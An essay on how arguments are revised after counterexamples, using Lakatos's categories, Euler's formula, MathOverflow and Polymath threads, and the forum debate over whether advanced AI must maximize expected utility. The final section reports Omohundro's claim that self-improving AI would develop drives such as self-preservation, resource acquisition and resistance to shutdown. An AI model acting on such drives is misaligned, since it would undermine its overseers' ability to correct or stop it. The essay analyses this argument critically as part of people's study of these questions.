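# How Arguments about AI Alignment and Cause Prioritization Are Revised after Counterexamples on Online Forums

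## Lakatos on counterexamples, and how forums record a revision

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Cause prioritization compares problems by how much good additional resources would do in each. Both fields are young, and people worked out much of their reasoning in public posts and comments on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the arguments there are informal. An author states a general claim and gives steps to support it, and readers look for counterexamples. A counterexample is a real or constructed case in which one of the argument's steps fails, or in which its premises or form seem to hold but its conclusion fails.

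Some authors respond to a counterexample by dropping the claim. Others narrow it, repair the step that failed, or redefine a word so that the counterexample no longer counts. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, developed a vocabulary for telling these replies apart. He worked it out for a theorem in geometry, and researchers have since applied it to online mathematics threads. A few years later he developed a second vocabulary, for judging whether a long series of revisions is making progress. Forum arguments fit neither vocabulary perfectly, because they rarely include a full proof and many concern machines that did not exist when the author wrote.

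### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

This section follows the geometry in some detail because the different replies to a counterexample are easier to recognise where nobody disputes the facts. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presents the history as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. Pupils named after Greek letters argue with their teacher, and footnotes name the mathematicians who held each view. Lakatos tidied the history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that one character makes a historical claim that Lakatos himself calls false in a footnote.

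The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or pyramid), where V is the number of vertices, or corners, E is the number of edges and F is the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 and tested it on prisms and pyramids.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

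1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board without tearing it. V and E stay the same and F drops by one, so the formula holds for the polyhedron exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals across every face that is not yet a triangle, until only triangles remain. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
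3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total stays the same in both cases. A single triangle remains at the end, and for a triangle 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Each step rests on an assumption. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, state these as three lemmas, or subsidiary claims that the proof needs. The first is that any polyhedron can be stretched flat once it has lost a face. The second is that every new diagonal creates a new face. The third is that removing a triangle always follows one of the two patterns, and that the process ends with one triangle.

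The assumption about removing triangles fails first. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube takes away no edges or vertices, so F drops by one and the total changes. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so this case refutes a step in the proof but not the conclusion. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample, and a case that refutes the conclusion a global one.

The teacher mends the step by adding one word, so that only *boundary* triangles may be removed. A pupil then removes eight of the cube's ten triangles in an order that leaves two disconnected ones, which changes the total again. The teacher openly states a new version, that some order of removal keeps the total constant. He declines to make "surreptitious changes in my position" by claiming that he had always meant something stricter by "boundary triangle". Another pupil objects that the teacher has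 given no method for finding this order. The first version of the step was false, though it looked obviously true. The new version may well be true, but it no longer looks obvious, and it loses the simple procedure that made the proof attractive.

### Five replies to a counterexample

A more serious counterexample is a solid cube with a cubical hollow inside it, whose surface consists of two nested cubes. Together they have 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula fails, because 16 − 24 + 12 is 4 instead of 2. Cauchy's first step also fails, because the surface will not stretch flat no matter which face one removes.

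One pupil demands what Lakatos calls surrender, which means giving up a claim once one accepts a counterexample. The pupil argues that a single exception is enough to refute the formula, so the class should scrap it and start again. The teacher agrees that the formula has a problem but keeps the proof. He thinks a proof is useful even when the claim is false, because it breaks the claim into parts and one can then ask which part is wrong.

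A pupil called Delta takes the opposite view. He says the nested cubes are a monster, not a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, which means keeping a claim by defining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts as an instance. This works only until the next counterexample, and the pupils raise many.

| Solid | V − E + F | Definition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so these are two polyhedra |
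| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two polygons meet at every edge |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | One can get from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex |
| Star polyhedron with twelve star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point in space, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
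| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | Every edge has two vertices |

Real mathematicians argued this way. According to Lakatos, Ernest de Jonquières maintained in 1890 that the nested cubes were two separate polyhedra. He also proposed the cross-section rule to exclude the picture frame, but the rule excludes some ordinary dented polyhedra too. Ludwig Schläfli had rejected the star polyhedron in 1852 because it did not satisfy the formula. Rejecting a solid for that reason makes the theorem empty, because the theorem then covers only polyhedra that satisfy the formula, and no discovery about solids could count against it.

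The star polyhedron also allows a gentler reply. It looks like a twelve-sided solid with a five-sided spike on every face. Counting its faces as twelve large five-pointed stars that pass through one another gives −6. Counting the triangles visible from outside, five on each of the twelve spikes, gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, which fits Euler's formula. *Euler’s theorem under the microscope* gives both counts. Lakatos used the term monster-adjusting for keeping a claim by reinterpreting a counterexample as a supporting instance. Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, allows that this may be the right remedy when the counterexample really is a misreading, and warns that otherwise it explains the problem away. Here each count is correct for its own notion of a face, but someone who counts only triangles will never learn why the other count gives −6, which has a good explanation.

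Exception-barring means accepting that the counterexample is real and restricting the claim to cases believed to be safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or tunnels. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, distinguishes this from monster-barring, which means denying that the counterexample is genuine. In practice people blur this distinction. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, report a discussion by the philosopher Ian Dove that describes a restriction to convex, simply connected solids as monster-barring, though by Werndl's test it looks more like exception-barring. Restricting the formula to convex solids is honest but crude, because it excludes many dented solids for which the formula holds. A restriction chosen only by looking at known exceptions may also let unknown ones through. Aberdein quotes the mathematician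 Henri Poincaré, who compared such a restriction to a fence built around a herd when some of the wolves might already be inside.

Lemma-incorporation means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making that step an explicit condition of the claim. The picture frame breaks the first step, because its tunnel prevents the surface from being flattened after one face is removed. The revised theorem therefore covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition, which comes from the proof itself, excludes both the picture frame and the nested cubes.

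Accepting the counterexamples as polyhedra, rather than excluding them by definition, also gave mathematicians a reason to look for a more general formula. For any closed surface in one piece whose faces have no holes, the modern theorem gives V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of tunnels. The picture frame has one tunnel, which gives 0. The star polyhedron, counted with twelve faces, is equivalent to a surface with four tunnels, which gives −6.

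### Why Lakatos ranked the repairs

Lakatos thought lemma-incorporation was better than the other repairs, and Werndl explains why. In monster-barring, monster-adjusting and exception-barring, one ignores how the conjecture is proved. The revised conjecture avoids the counterexamples found so far, but it remains unclear whether it holds for the new definition. Lemma-incorporation shows why the excluded cases fail and provides an argument for the cases that remain.

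The same thing happened in the theory of functions. Cauchy had claimed that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. This can fail if the values only settle down at each point separately, but it holds if they settle down at a common rate everywhere, a condition now called uniform convergence. Mathematicians adopted that definition because the proof needed it, and Lakatos credited Philipp Seidel's 1847 work with the method.

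The method has limits, because not every counterexample breaks a visible step. The cylinder makes V − E + F equal to 1, yet it does stretch flat once its circular top is removed, so the first step appears to survive. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different task, finding a hidden lemma that the proof relied on without stating it. For the cylinder, a plausible candidate is that every face has corners that can be joined by diagonals.

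Every added condition also makes the claim smaller, and if one goes on adding them the theorem ends up as empty as Schläfli's. A blanket ban on tunnels excludes some solids that obey the formula. The encyclopedia's example is a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. (It gets there by luck. The tunnel lowers the total by two, and each of the two ring-shaped faces raises it by one.)

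Werndl adds an objection that matters more for informal subjects. She studied how mathematicians justify their definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how changing systems behave in the long run. Often they justified a definition because it captured an idea that people already had and found useful for describing the world, not because it made a proof work. So changing a definition in response to a counterexample is not always an evasion. Sometimes the counterexample shows that the earlier wording was a poor statement of what everyone meant. But a monster-barrer will say the same thing, so one needs some evidence of what the author meant before the counterexample appeared.

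Aberdein compares monster-barring to the "no true Scotsman" move, which the philosopher Antony Flew described in 1975. A man who believes that no Scotsman takes sugar with his porridge meets one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman does. Delta's argument has the same structure. In moving the goalposts, by contrast, the claim keeps its wording, but its defender demands more proof after someone has met the agreed standard. In a motte-and-bailey, a term that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced in 2005, the speaker asserts a bold claim, retreats under attack to a modest one that goes by the same name and is easy to defend, and returns to the bold one when the critic has left. Monster-barring is better in one respect, because Delta keeps to his new definitions and the class can test them, whereas a motte-and-bailey depends on never settling which claim the speaker is defending.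 A reader can't identify a motte-and-bailey from a single reply and needs a record of what the same person said before and after it.

### Research programmes

These methods classify single replies to counterexamples. A scientific theory may go through dozens of such replies, and by 1970 Lakatos was asking when a long series of them is worth continuing. He studied research programmes, each a series of theories that share central claims, called the hard core. Scientists protect the hard core by changing other assumptions, called the protective belt.

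To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and also assumptions about which bodies exist, how heavy they are and where they started. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but logic does not settle which. Newtonians kept the laws and looked for an unseen body. Lakatos thought this reasonable, and it was his main disagreement with Karl Popper, who held that scientists should reject a refuted theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory and kept the theory anyway. Copernicus's system implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838.

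If it can be rational to protect a claim from contrary evidence, we need another way to tell good programmes from bad. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of these are confirmed, and degenerating otherwise. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out when a comet would return, and it did. Einstein's theory predicted that stars near the sun would appear displaced during an eclipse, which no one had thought to check. Lakatos's stock example of degeneration was Marxism. Its bold early predictions failed, and in his view its defenders then explained each failure with an assumption made for the purpose.

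A prediction can concern a fact that is already known. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as novel if nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it and no rival predicts it. Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein developed his theory, but he had built the theory to solve other problems, and it also gave the correct orbit. The amendment matters for forum arguments because authors often cite recent events as support. Those events support an argument more strongly if its author posted it before they happened or developed it for another purpose.

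Many philosophical arguments predict nothing observable. Lakatos had a version of the test for these as well, which he used against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of scientific confirmation. Carnap solved a number of the sub-problems his work generated, which made it look productive, but he had begun by asking how facts support scientific theories and ended with technical results about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought a programme could fairly change its problem if the new one was at least as interesting, but that it degenerated when its members mostly solved difficulties of their own making.

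The verdicts can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the programme attributing group differences in average IQ to environment was degenerating compared with the one attributing them to heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large gains in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

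Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that two categories are too few and proposes a third, the stagnant programme. Such a programme has gone so long without a confirmed prediction that its own researchers see this as a problem, but no rival is doing better. The obstacle lies outside the theory, in the cost or reach of experiments, rather than in a false assumption or a badly posed question. The subject is also important enough that people keep putting serious effort into it. His examples come from fundamental physics, where some theories concern energies around 10¹⁵ GeV and present colliders reach about 10⁴ GeV.

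Arguments about very capable AI were in a similar position for years, because there were no systems to test them on. The category of stagnation therefore fits them, but it is also a convenient excuse. Branahl lets each discipline decide how long a wait is too long, which leaves the decision largely to people with a stake in the answer. Requiring a specific outside obstacle is a better safeguard, because a claim's defenders can no longer use stagnation as an excuse once systems exist on which someone could test it.

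### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos set no time limit either, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend challenged him on this. A degenerating programme can always recover, as the IQ case later showed, so its supporters can always ask, in Feyerabend's words (quoted by Branahl), "why not wait a bit longer?" If the test obliges people to quit, it will sometimes end a programme that was about to succeed, but without that obligation it is hard to see how the test differs from having no rule.

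Lakatos replied that his test was meant to appraise a programme's present state, not to advise scientists. They may go on with a degenerating programme, he said, if they openly admit its failures. Feyerabend was not satisfied and compared this to a state whose police can call people criminals but never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in the letters between the two men and treats the problem as open.

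Someone studying how arguments change mostly needs to appraise them, and can check whether an author met the duty to admit failures by conceding that a prediction had failed or that an assumption had been dropped. The objection has more force in cause prioritization, where people are deciding where to send money. A donor who learns that the case for a cause is degenerating, but that it would not be irrational to continue, still does not know what to do.

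### What the forums preserve

Most arguments leave a poor record of how they changed. Aberdein describes a distinction between the front of mathematics, the finished work in journals and textbooks, and the back, what mathematicians say to each other in private. Revisions mostly happen at the back. Aberdein and Ashton discuss the logician Ralph Johnson's related idea that a full argument contains both reasons for a conclusion and replies to objections. Johnson thought that mathematical proofs lack the replies, and Dove answered that the exchanges over Euler's formula supply them. On a forum, objections and replies appear directly beneath the claim, with names and dates.

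LessWrong is the oldest of the three sites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for more technical work. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. The Effective Altruism Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it on a version of LessWrong's software, so the three sites share most of their features.

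Comments are the most useful of these for tracing a revision. Each has a date and a permanent link, and critics often quote the sentence they are attacking, so the original wording can survive in a comment after the author changes the post. Votes are harder to interpret. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with higher standing on the site count for more. Comments also have a separate agreement score, so a reader can upvote an objection for being good while disagreeing with it. But a vote cast before a correction stays in the total unless the voter changes it, so a high score is weak evidence that an argument withstood criticism.

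Many authors mark changes themselves with the word "edit" and a date, and some put a note at the top of an old post saying that they no longer agree with it, or agree only in part. Authors also use an "epistemic status" line near the start of a post to state how confident they are and on what basis. This records the strength of the claim before anyone has objected. An author who wrote "speculative" has less to take back than one who wrote that the conclusion was nearly certain. These practices are voluntary, and an author can rewrite a paragraph without saying so.

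LessWrong also has an annual review, which began in December 2019 with posts from 2018. Members nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and vote on which have held up. Authors sometimes review their own posts. Few other places have a process for revisiting old arguments, and the reviews contain some of the plainest admissions of error on the site. But they cover only posts that someone still cared enough about to nominate, so they probably miss many abandoned arguments.

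That is a weakness of the whole record. An author who gives up a claim may write a retraction, but may also just stop replying, and an author who thinks the objection worthless may stop replying too. The two silences look the same. Some of the discussion also takes place in private documents and conversations, and only the outcome reaches the forum. What the public record does allow is four questions about any argument that has met a counterexample:

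1. **What did the author claim?** The answer should come from the original wording, including its scope and stated confidence, since later summaries by either side tend to drift.
2. **Did the counterexample hit the conclusion or a step?** If only a step failed, the conclusion may still be true and the author may need a different argument for it. If the conclusion failed, then some step failed as well, and it may be one that nobody had written down.
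3. **What wording or assumption changed?** A new definition suggests monster-barring, a narrower scope suggests exception-barring, and a new condition taken from the broken step is lemma-incorporation. Sometimes nothing changed except the emphasis.
4. **Did the change yield a new testable claim?** For a claim about AI systems this could be a prediction about how some model will behave. For a philosophical claim it could be a verdict on a case that the author had not considered when making the repair.

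## Online mathematics as a comparison case

Mathematicians also argue in public threads where each comment shows who posted it and when, and they can usually check a counterexample quickly. Their threads therefore give some idea of how people revise claims when nobody can dispute the facts for long. Ursula Martin and Alison Pease, two researchers at Queen Mary University of London, studied MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and Polymath, a series of projects in which volunteers try to prove a result together in the comments of a blog. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao began Polymath in 2009.

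### Corrections on MathOverflow

Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, sampled 100 questions about group theory, the study of symmetry, and read the replies. The most common type of question, 36% of the sample, asked whether a mathematical statement is true or under what conditions. Users answered 78% of the questions reasonably well and gave partial help with another 12%. Explicit examples appeared in 34% of the responses, as evidence for a conjecture or as counterexamples to one, and 56% of the responses cited published research.

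In 37% of the discussions, someone noticed an error and the participants corrected it politely. People often invited correction in advance with phrases such as "I may be wrong but...", which left them with little to lose by conceding.

The 37% figure covers only errors that people discussed, and Martin and Pease say they have no idea how many there were in total. They also left out cases where a reply refuted a conjecture that the questioner had only asked about. The figure also does not show how often people conceded after someone pointed out an error, which one would want to know when comparing MathOverflow with other forums.

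### The windmill problem

Mini-polymaths are Polymath projects that use problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *Minipolymath3 project*, Tao (2011) opened the third one at 8:00 pm on 19 July 2011 with the following problem.

The problem concerns a finite set of at least two points in the plane, with no three on one line. A line through one of the points, the pivot, rotates clockwise about it until it meets another point of the set. That point becomes the new pivot, and the process, called a windmill, continues clockwise forever. The task is to show that the starting point and starting line can be chosen so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely many times.

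Sanderson and Verma (2019), in *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)*, report that only 22 of the 563 contestants got full marks on the problem. Their solution depends on counting the points on each side of a rotating line. When the line changes pivot, the old pivot moves to the side that the new pivot has just left, so the two counts never change. Suppose the number of points is odd and the line starts with equally many on each side. After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position and still divides the points equally, so it must pass through its original pivot again. Every other point is now on the opposite side of the line, which can only happen if the line has hit it. The motion then repeats forever. The argument needs a small adjustment for an even number of points.

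The online group had a solution after 74 minutes. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, counted 27 participants and 174 comments, and gave each comment one label for its main activity:

| Main activity | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
| Conjectures | 20% |
| Proof | 14% |
| Concepts | 10% |
| Other, such as clarifications, cross-references and social remarks | 23% |

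Most of the work was therefore not proof. Pease and Martin (2018) later reported in *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* that 83% of the comments about examples concerned counterexamples or cases whose status was still undetermined. A published proof would normally omit nearly all of these.

### Three challenges in the thread

At 8:17 a participant called Jerzy proposed an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre. He argued that once the line reached a corner, it would go round the corners forever and never return to the centre. That would refute the statement the participants were trying to prove. He added, "I must be missing something here".

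Two people answered at 8:21 that the line does return. If the corners are A, B and C, going clockwise, and the centre is M, a line that starts at M and first hits A goes on to C, then back to M, then to B and A. One of the two said that the line alternates between the centre and the corners, which is slightly wrong, because it visits two corners between visits to the centre. At 8:31 Jerzy explained that he had mistakenly pictured a half-line, which extends from the pivot in one direction only. His example was right for that process, because a half-line that reaches A from the centre points away from the triangle, swings round the outside to B and then to C, and never touches M again.

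The same triangle misled someone else at 9:35 for a different reason. This person started the line at a corner and found that it never reached the centre. A full line also never reaches the centre if it starts along the outside, but the problem only asks for some starting position that works. Eight minutes later, the person admitted having misunderstood the question.

At 8:31, someone suggested that any starting point and any line might work. Four minutes later, a reply gave a genuine counterexample, a line that starts along the outer boundary and can stay there forever. But at 8:50 an anonymous participant was still arguing that only the starting point mattered.

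A third challenge threatened the solution itself. At 8:47 Justin Smith observed that the number of points on each side of the line seemed to stay constant. At 9:13 a participant called Austin posted the five points A (0, 2), B (3, 2), C (3, 0), D (0, 0) and E (2, 1). A line through D and E has A and B on one side and C on the other. As the line rotates about D, it next reaches C, with A, B and E on one side and no points on the other. The count appears to have changed from two and one to three and none.

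The reply was that Austin had counted while the line was touching two points. Just after the line moves on from the first position, E joins A and B, which leaves three points on one side and one on the other. Just after it moves on from the second, D is on the side that had been empty, which gives the same split. In Lakatos's terms, this was an attempted local counterexample, aimed at a step rather than the conclusion. It failed, but it showed that the step needed a rule about when to count, which Smith had not stated.

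### Why the triangle counts as monster-adjusting

Martin and Pease class the half-line exchange as monster-adjusting, in which one person sees an object as a counterexample and another sees it as a supporting example because they understand some concept differently. They distinguish this from monster-barring, which changes the concept that the conjecture is about, such as "polyhedron". Monster-adjusting changes a concept used to define it, such as "face". Other participants changed Jerzy's idea of the rotating line, so his counterexample became a case where the theorem holds. Nobody told him that a triangle with a point in the middle was not a proper set of points, which would have been monster-barring.

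Martin and Pease suggest that the name "windmill" caused the trouble. Each sail of a real windmill extends from the centre in one direction, so the word may have made people picture a half-line. This is only a hypothesis, but it adds a possible source of hidden assumptions to Lakatos's account of how to find and repair them.

Monster-adjusting is also easier to defend here than it was with the star polyhedron, where choosing the convenient count of faces hid something interesting. Jerzy had misread the word "line" in the problem, which has a standard meaning, so correcting him hid nothing.

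### How far the categories can be trusted

Martin and Pease warn that one could fit most of their examples into Lakatos's categories "with sufficient ingenuity", and that the choice of category depends heavily on context. In one example from MathOverflow, the mathematician Derek Holt described a way to build arbitrarily long chains of subgroups, each containing the one before, using an odd prime number q. Another user asked why q had to be odd, and Holt agreed that it did not. Martin and Pease treat this as monster-adjusting in light of the larger conversation. They say that, read alone, the exchange could be a variation on exception-barring in which someone strengthens a claim by removing an unnecessary condition.

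Even the triangle could be read as a case of monster-barring, which Werndl describes as the reply that a counterexample is not real because someone has misunderstood a definition in the conjecture. The others told Jerzy roughly that. Martin and Pease could answer that the triangle remained an instance of the theorem. Their reading seems better, but no fact about the thread would settle the disagreement, because it is about where to draw the boundary between two labels.

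The percentages also depend on who did the coding and how. In the windmill thread, each comment got one main label, so a comment that used an example to suggest a proof strategy counted only once. For the first mini-polymath, a problem about a grasshopper jumping along a line, Pease and Martin allowed overlapping labels and applied codes 646 times to 160 comments. Pease did most of that coding and resolved differences with Martin by discussion. This is sensible for exploratory work, but it does not measure how often two people working separately would choose the same label. Until someone measures that for forum arguments, the wording of a claim before and after an objection is safer evidence than the label given to the reply.

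### Lakatos's methods as a game

A more formal approach fixes in advance which replies are available. Pease and colleagues did this in 2017 by turning Lakatos's theory into turn-taking rules for a dialogue game, as described in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (Corneli, Martin and colleagues, 2018). A proponent defends a conjecture and an opponent attacks it. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) explains that several people can share a role and that the roles are interchangeable. The game's inference rules all take the form "typically B follows from A", so a player can withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up.

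The opponent typically raises a counterexample. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Concept Blends in Combinatorial Creativity*, which Pease co-wrote with Confalonieri, Corneli and others, defines the possible replies for a related game. To see how these replies differ, suppose the proponent claims that every positive integer has an even number of divisors. The numbers 2 and 3 have two divisors each, but 4 has three (1, 2 and 4).

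| Reply | What the proponent does | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Accepts that 4 refutes it | The proponent abandons it |
| Piecemeal exclusion | Sees that 9 and 16 fail in the same way and excludes the whole class | It now covers every integer that is not a perfect square |
| Strategic withdrawal | Starts from cases that work, such as 2 and 3, and retreats to a class that contains them | It now covers only prime numbers |
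| Monster-barring | Says that squares are not integers in the intended sense | The words stay the same, but "integer" covers less |
| Monster-adjusting | Counts 2 twice, because 4 = 2 × 2 | The words stay the same, but "number of divisors" has a new meaning |

Piecemeal exclusion and strategic withdrawal are both forms of exception-barring. Withdrawal is more cautious, but it gives up 6, 8 and 10, which are not counterexamples. Piecemeal exclusion and monster-barring leave the claim covering the same numbers, and differ only in whether the proponent admits to having narrowed it. Monster-adjusting keeps the claim true for every integer, but only because it counts divisors in a new way that always pairs them.

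Lemma-incorporation requires a proof. Here the natural proof pairs each divisor with the number it must be multiplied by, so for 12 the pairs are 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4. The pairing fails when a divisor is its own partner, which happens only for squares. The proponent still restricts the claim to non-squares, as before, but now knows why that restriction is the right one.

Pease and colleagues' game runs on software that keeps a shared record of the moves and works out which proof or theory currently stands. The software first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. In the simplest case, which Confalonieri and colleagues sketch, a counterexample attacks the argument for a conjecture, a monster-barring reply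 attacks the counterexample, and the conjecture stands again.

This kind of calculation shows which objections remain unanswered. But it takes the attacks as given, so an evasive redefinition restores the conjecture as well as an honest one unless another player attacks the redefinition. Confalonieri and colleagues add that standard frameworks of this type assume stable definitions and conclusions, which Lakatos's moves change. Players can therefore use the game to record a dispute over the meaning of a word, but they have to settle it themselves.

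### What arguments about AI and charity lack

Jerzy's mistake lasted 14 minutes, largely because everyone could look up the problem and agree on what a line is. Suppose someone claims that a highly capable AI would resist being switched off, and a critic points to a chatbot that users switch off every day. The author may reply that this chatbot is not highly capable. The author could have meant that all along or could be monster-barring. If the author didn't define "highly capable" in the original post, the critic has no agreed definition to appeal to.

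Mathematicians can also challenge a particular step. Austin's five points challenged one claim in the solution, so the others could see which part might be wrong. This works for long proofs too. In 2010 a paper offered a plausible proof that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Martin and Pease recount that senior researchers organised a rapid public analysis through their blogs, and that the paper was then withdrawn. A forum post often argues in ordinary prose and leaves out some steps. If its conclusion fails in some case, readers may not be able to tell which premise was wrong, and the author can give up whichever one matters least.

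The largest difference between mathematics and arguments about AI alignment or cause prioritization is how easily a counterexample can be checked. Anyone could check Austin's example by hand. If a critic says that a charity's programme failed in one region, its supporters may answer that the local staff ran it badly, and finding out who is right may take another trial and several years. Claims about an AI that nobody has built may be impossible to test.

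The windmill group also had an advantage that research mathematicians often lack, which was good reason to trust that the statement was true, since it came from a competition. So when the triangle seemed to refute it, Jerzy first suspected that he had misread it. If forum users responded to counterexamples this way, they would defend false claims as well as true ones.

MathOverflow has a companion site, meta.mathoverflow, for less technical questions, including how the discipline is developing. Martin and Pease saw little serious disagreement in their sample of group-theory discussions and more debate on the companion site. They attribute the lack of disagreement partly to MathOverflow's house rules and partly to participants arguing from shared, checkable knowledge. They did not count disagreements on the companion site, so the comparison is only an impression. Still, it suggests that mathematicians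 argue more when their questions are harder to check. If authors on the AI and charity forums concede less often than mathematicians, that alone would not show that they are more stubborn.

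## The argument that advanced AI must maximize expected utility

One influential forum argument about AI rests partly on mathematics, so readers can check that part roughly as the windmill group checked Austin's five points. The argument concerns expected utility maximizers, agents whose choices we can represent as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose a gamble offers a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 to the agent and a 70% chance of one worth 2. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so the agent chooses it over a guaranteed outcome worth 4. An agent counts as an expected utility maximizer if it chooses as if it did this calculation, whether or not it actually does.

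Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument runs as follows:

1. If we cannot represent an agent as an expected utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

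People usually cite "coherence theorems" to support the first premise. Many then add that an AI that maximizes expected utility would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off, which is how the argument becomes part of the wider case for AI catastrophe.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The simplest example involves preferences that go round in a circle. Someone prefers bananas to cherries, cherries to apples and apples to bananas, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. After this series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, she has an apple again and three cents less.

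Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied the idea to machines in a 2007 talk that Self-Aware Systems (2007) published. He argued that it would not matter in the end whether developers started with neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers. A system that could improve itself would look for and remove ways it could lose resources or die, until it resembled the rational agent of economics. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) derived four drives from this, which were efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He also offered to prove the standard theorem about expected utility by assuming only that an agent avoids such vulnerabilities, instead of using the usual axioms.

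Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wider audience with his essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities". He worked through small examples and cited Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of the professional versions. He wrote that expected utility was the only structure with a "great big family of discovered theorems" behind it. Bales says in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired his own statement of the argument.

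### Shah's twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the inference that an AI must pursue goals if it maximizes expected utility. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action the agent would take after each possible history of the world and 0 to every other action. The agent always gets the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, but nobody would say that such a robot pursues goals or worry that it might seize power.

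The robot is a counterexample to the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals. It may also make the conclusion empty, much as Schläfli made Euler's formula empty by counting only solids that satisfied it as polyhedra. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, we learn nothing about what an AI will do from knowing that it will maximize one. Shah still thought that people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but he based this expectation on facts about people and training, and argued that the theorems did not support it.

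Few people disputed the logic of Shah's argument. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called it technically sound but thought that Shah had missed a connection between coherence and goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The most developed reply was *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by Katja Grace (2021), who runs AI Impacts. Grace agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argued that it can still make some behaviour more likely.

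Grace's main example is an assistant that handles a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows evening visits only. It now pays $6 for less than it originally had for $5. If the assistant wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, but weighs these two aims differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. The assistant then has a reason to change, and its makers and users have a reason to change it if they can. Grace guesses that the corrected version will usually want much the same things as before and pursue them more effectively.

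In her reply, Grace gives up the claim of logical implication and defends a tendency instead. This is fair, because she states the weaker claim openly. But the weaker claim lacks the certainty of a theorem, and she says that nobody knows how strong the tendency is. Humans, for example, have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

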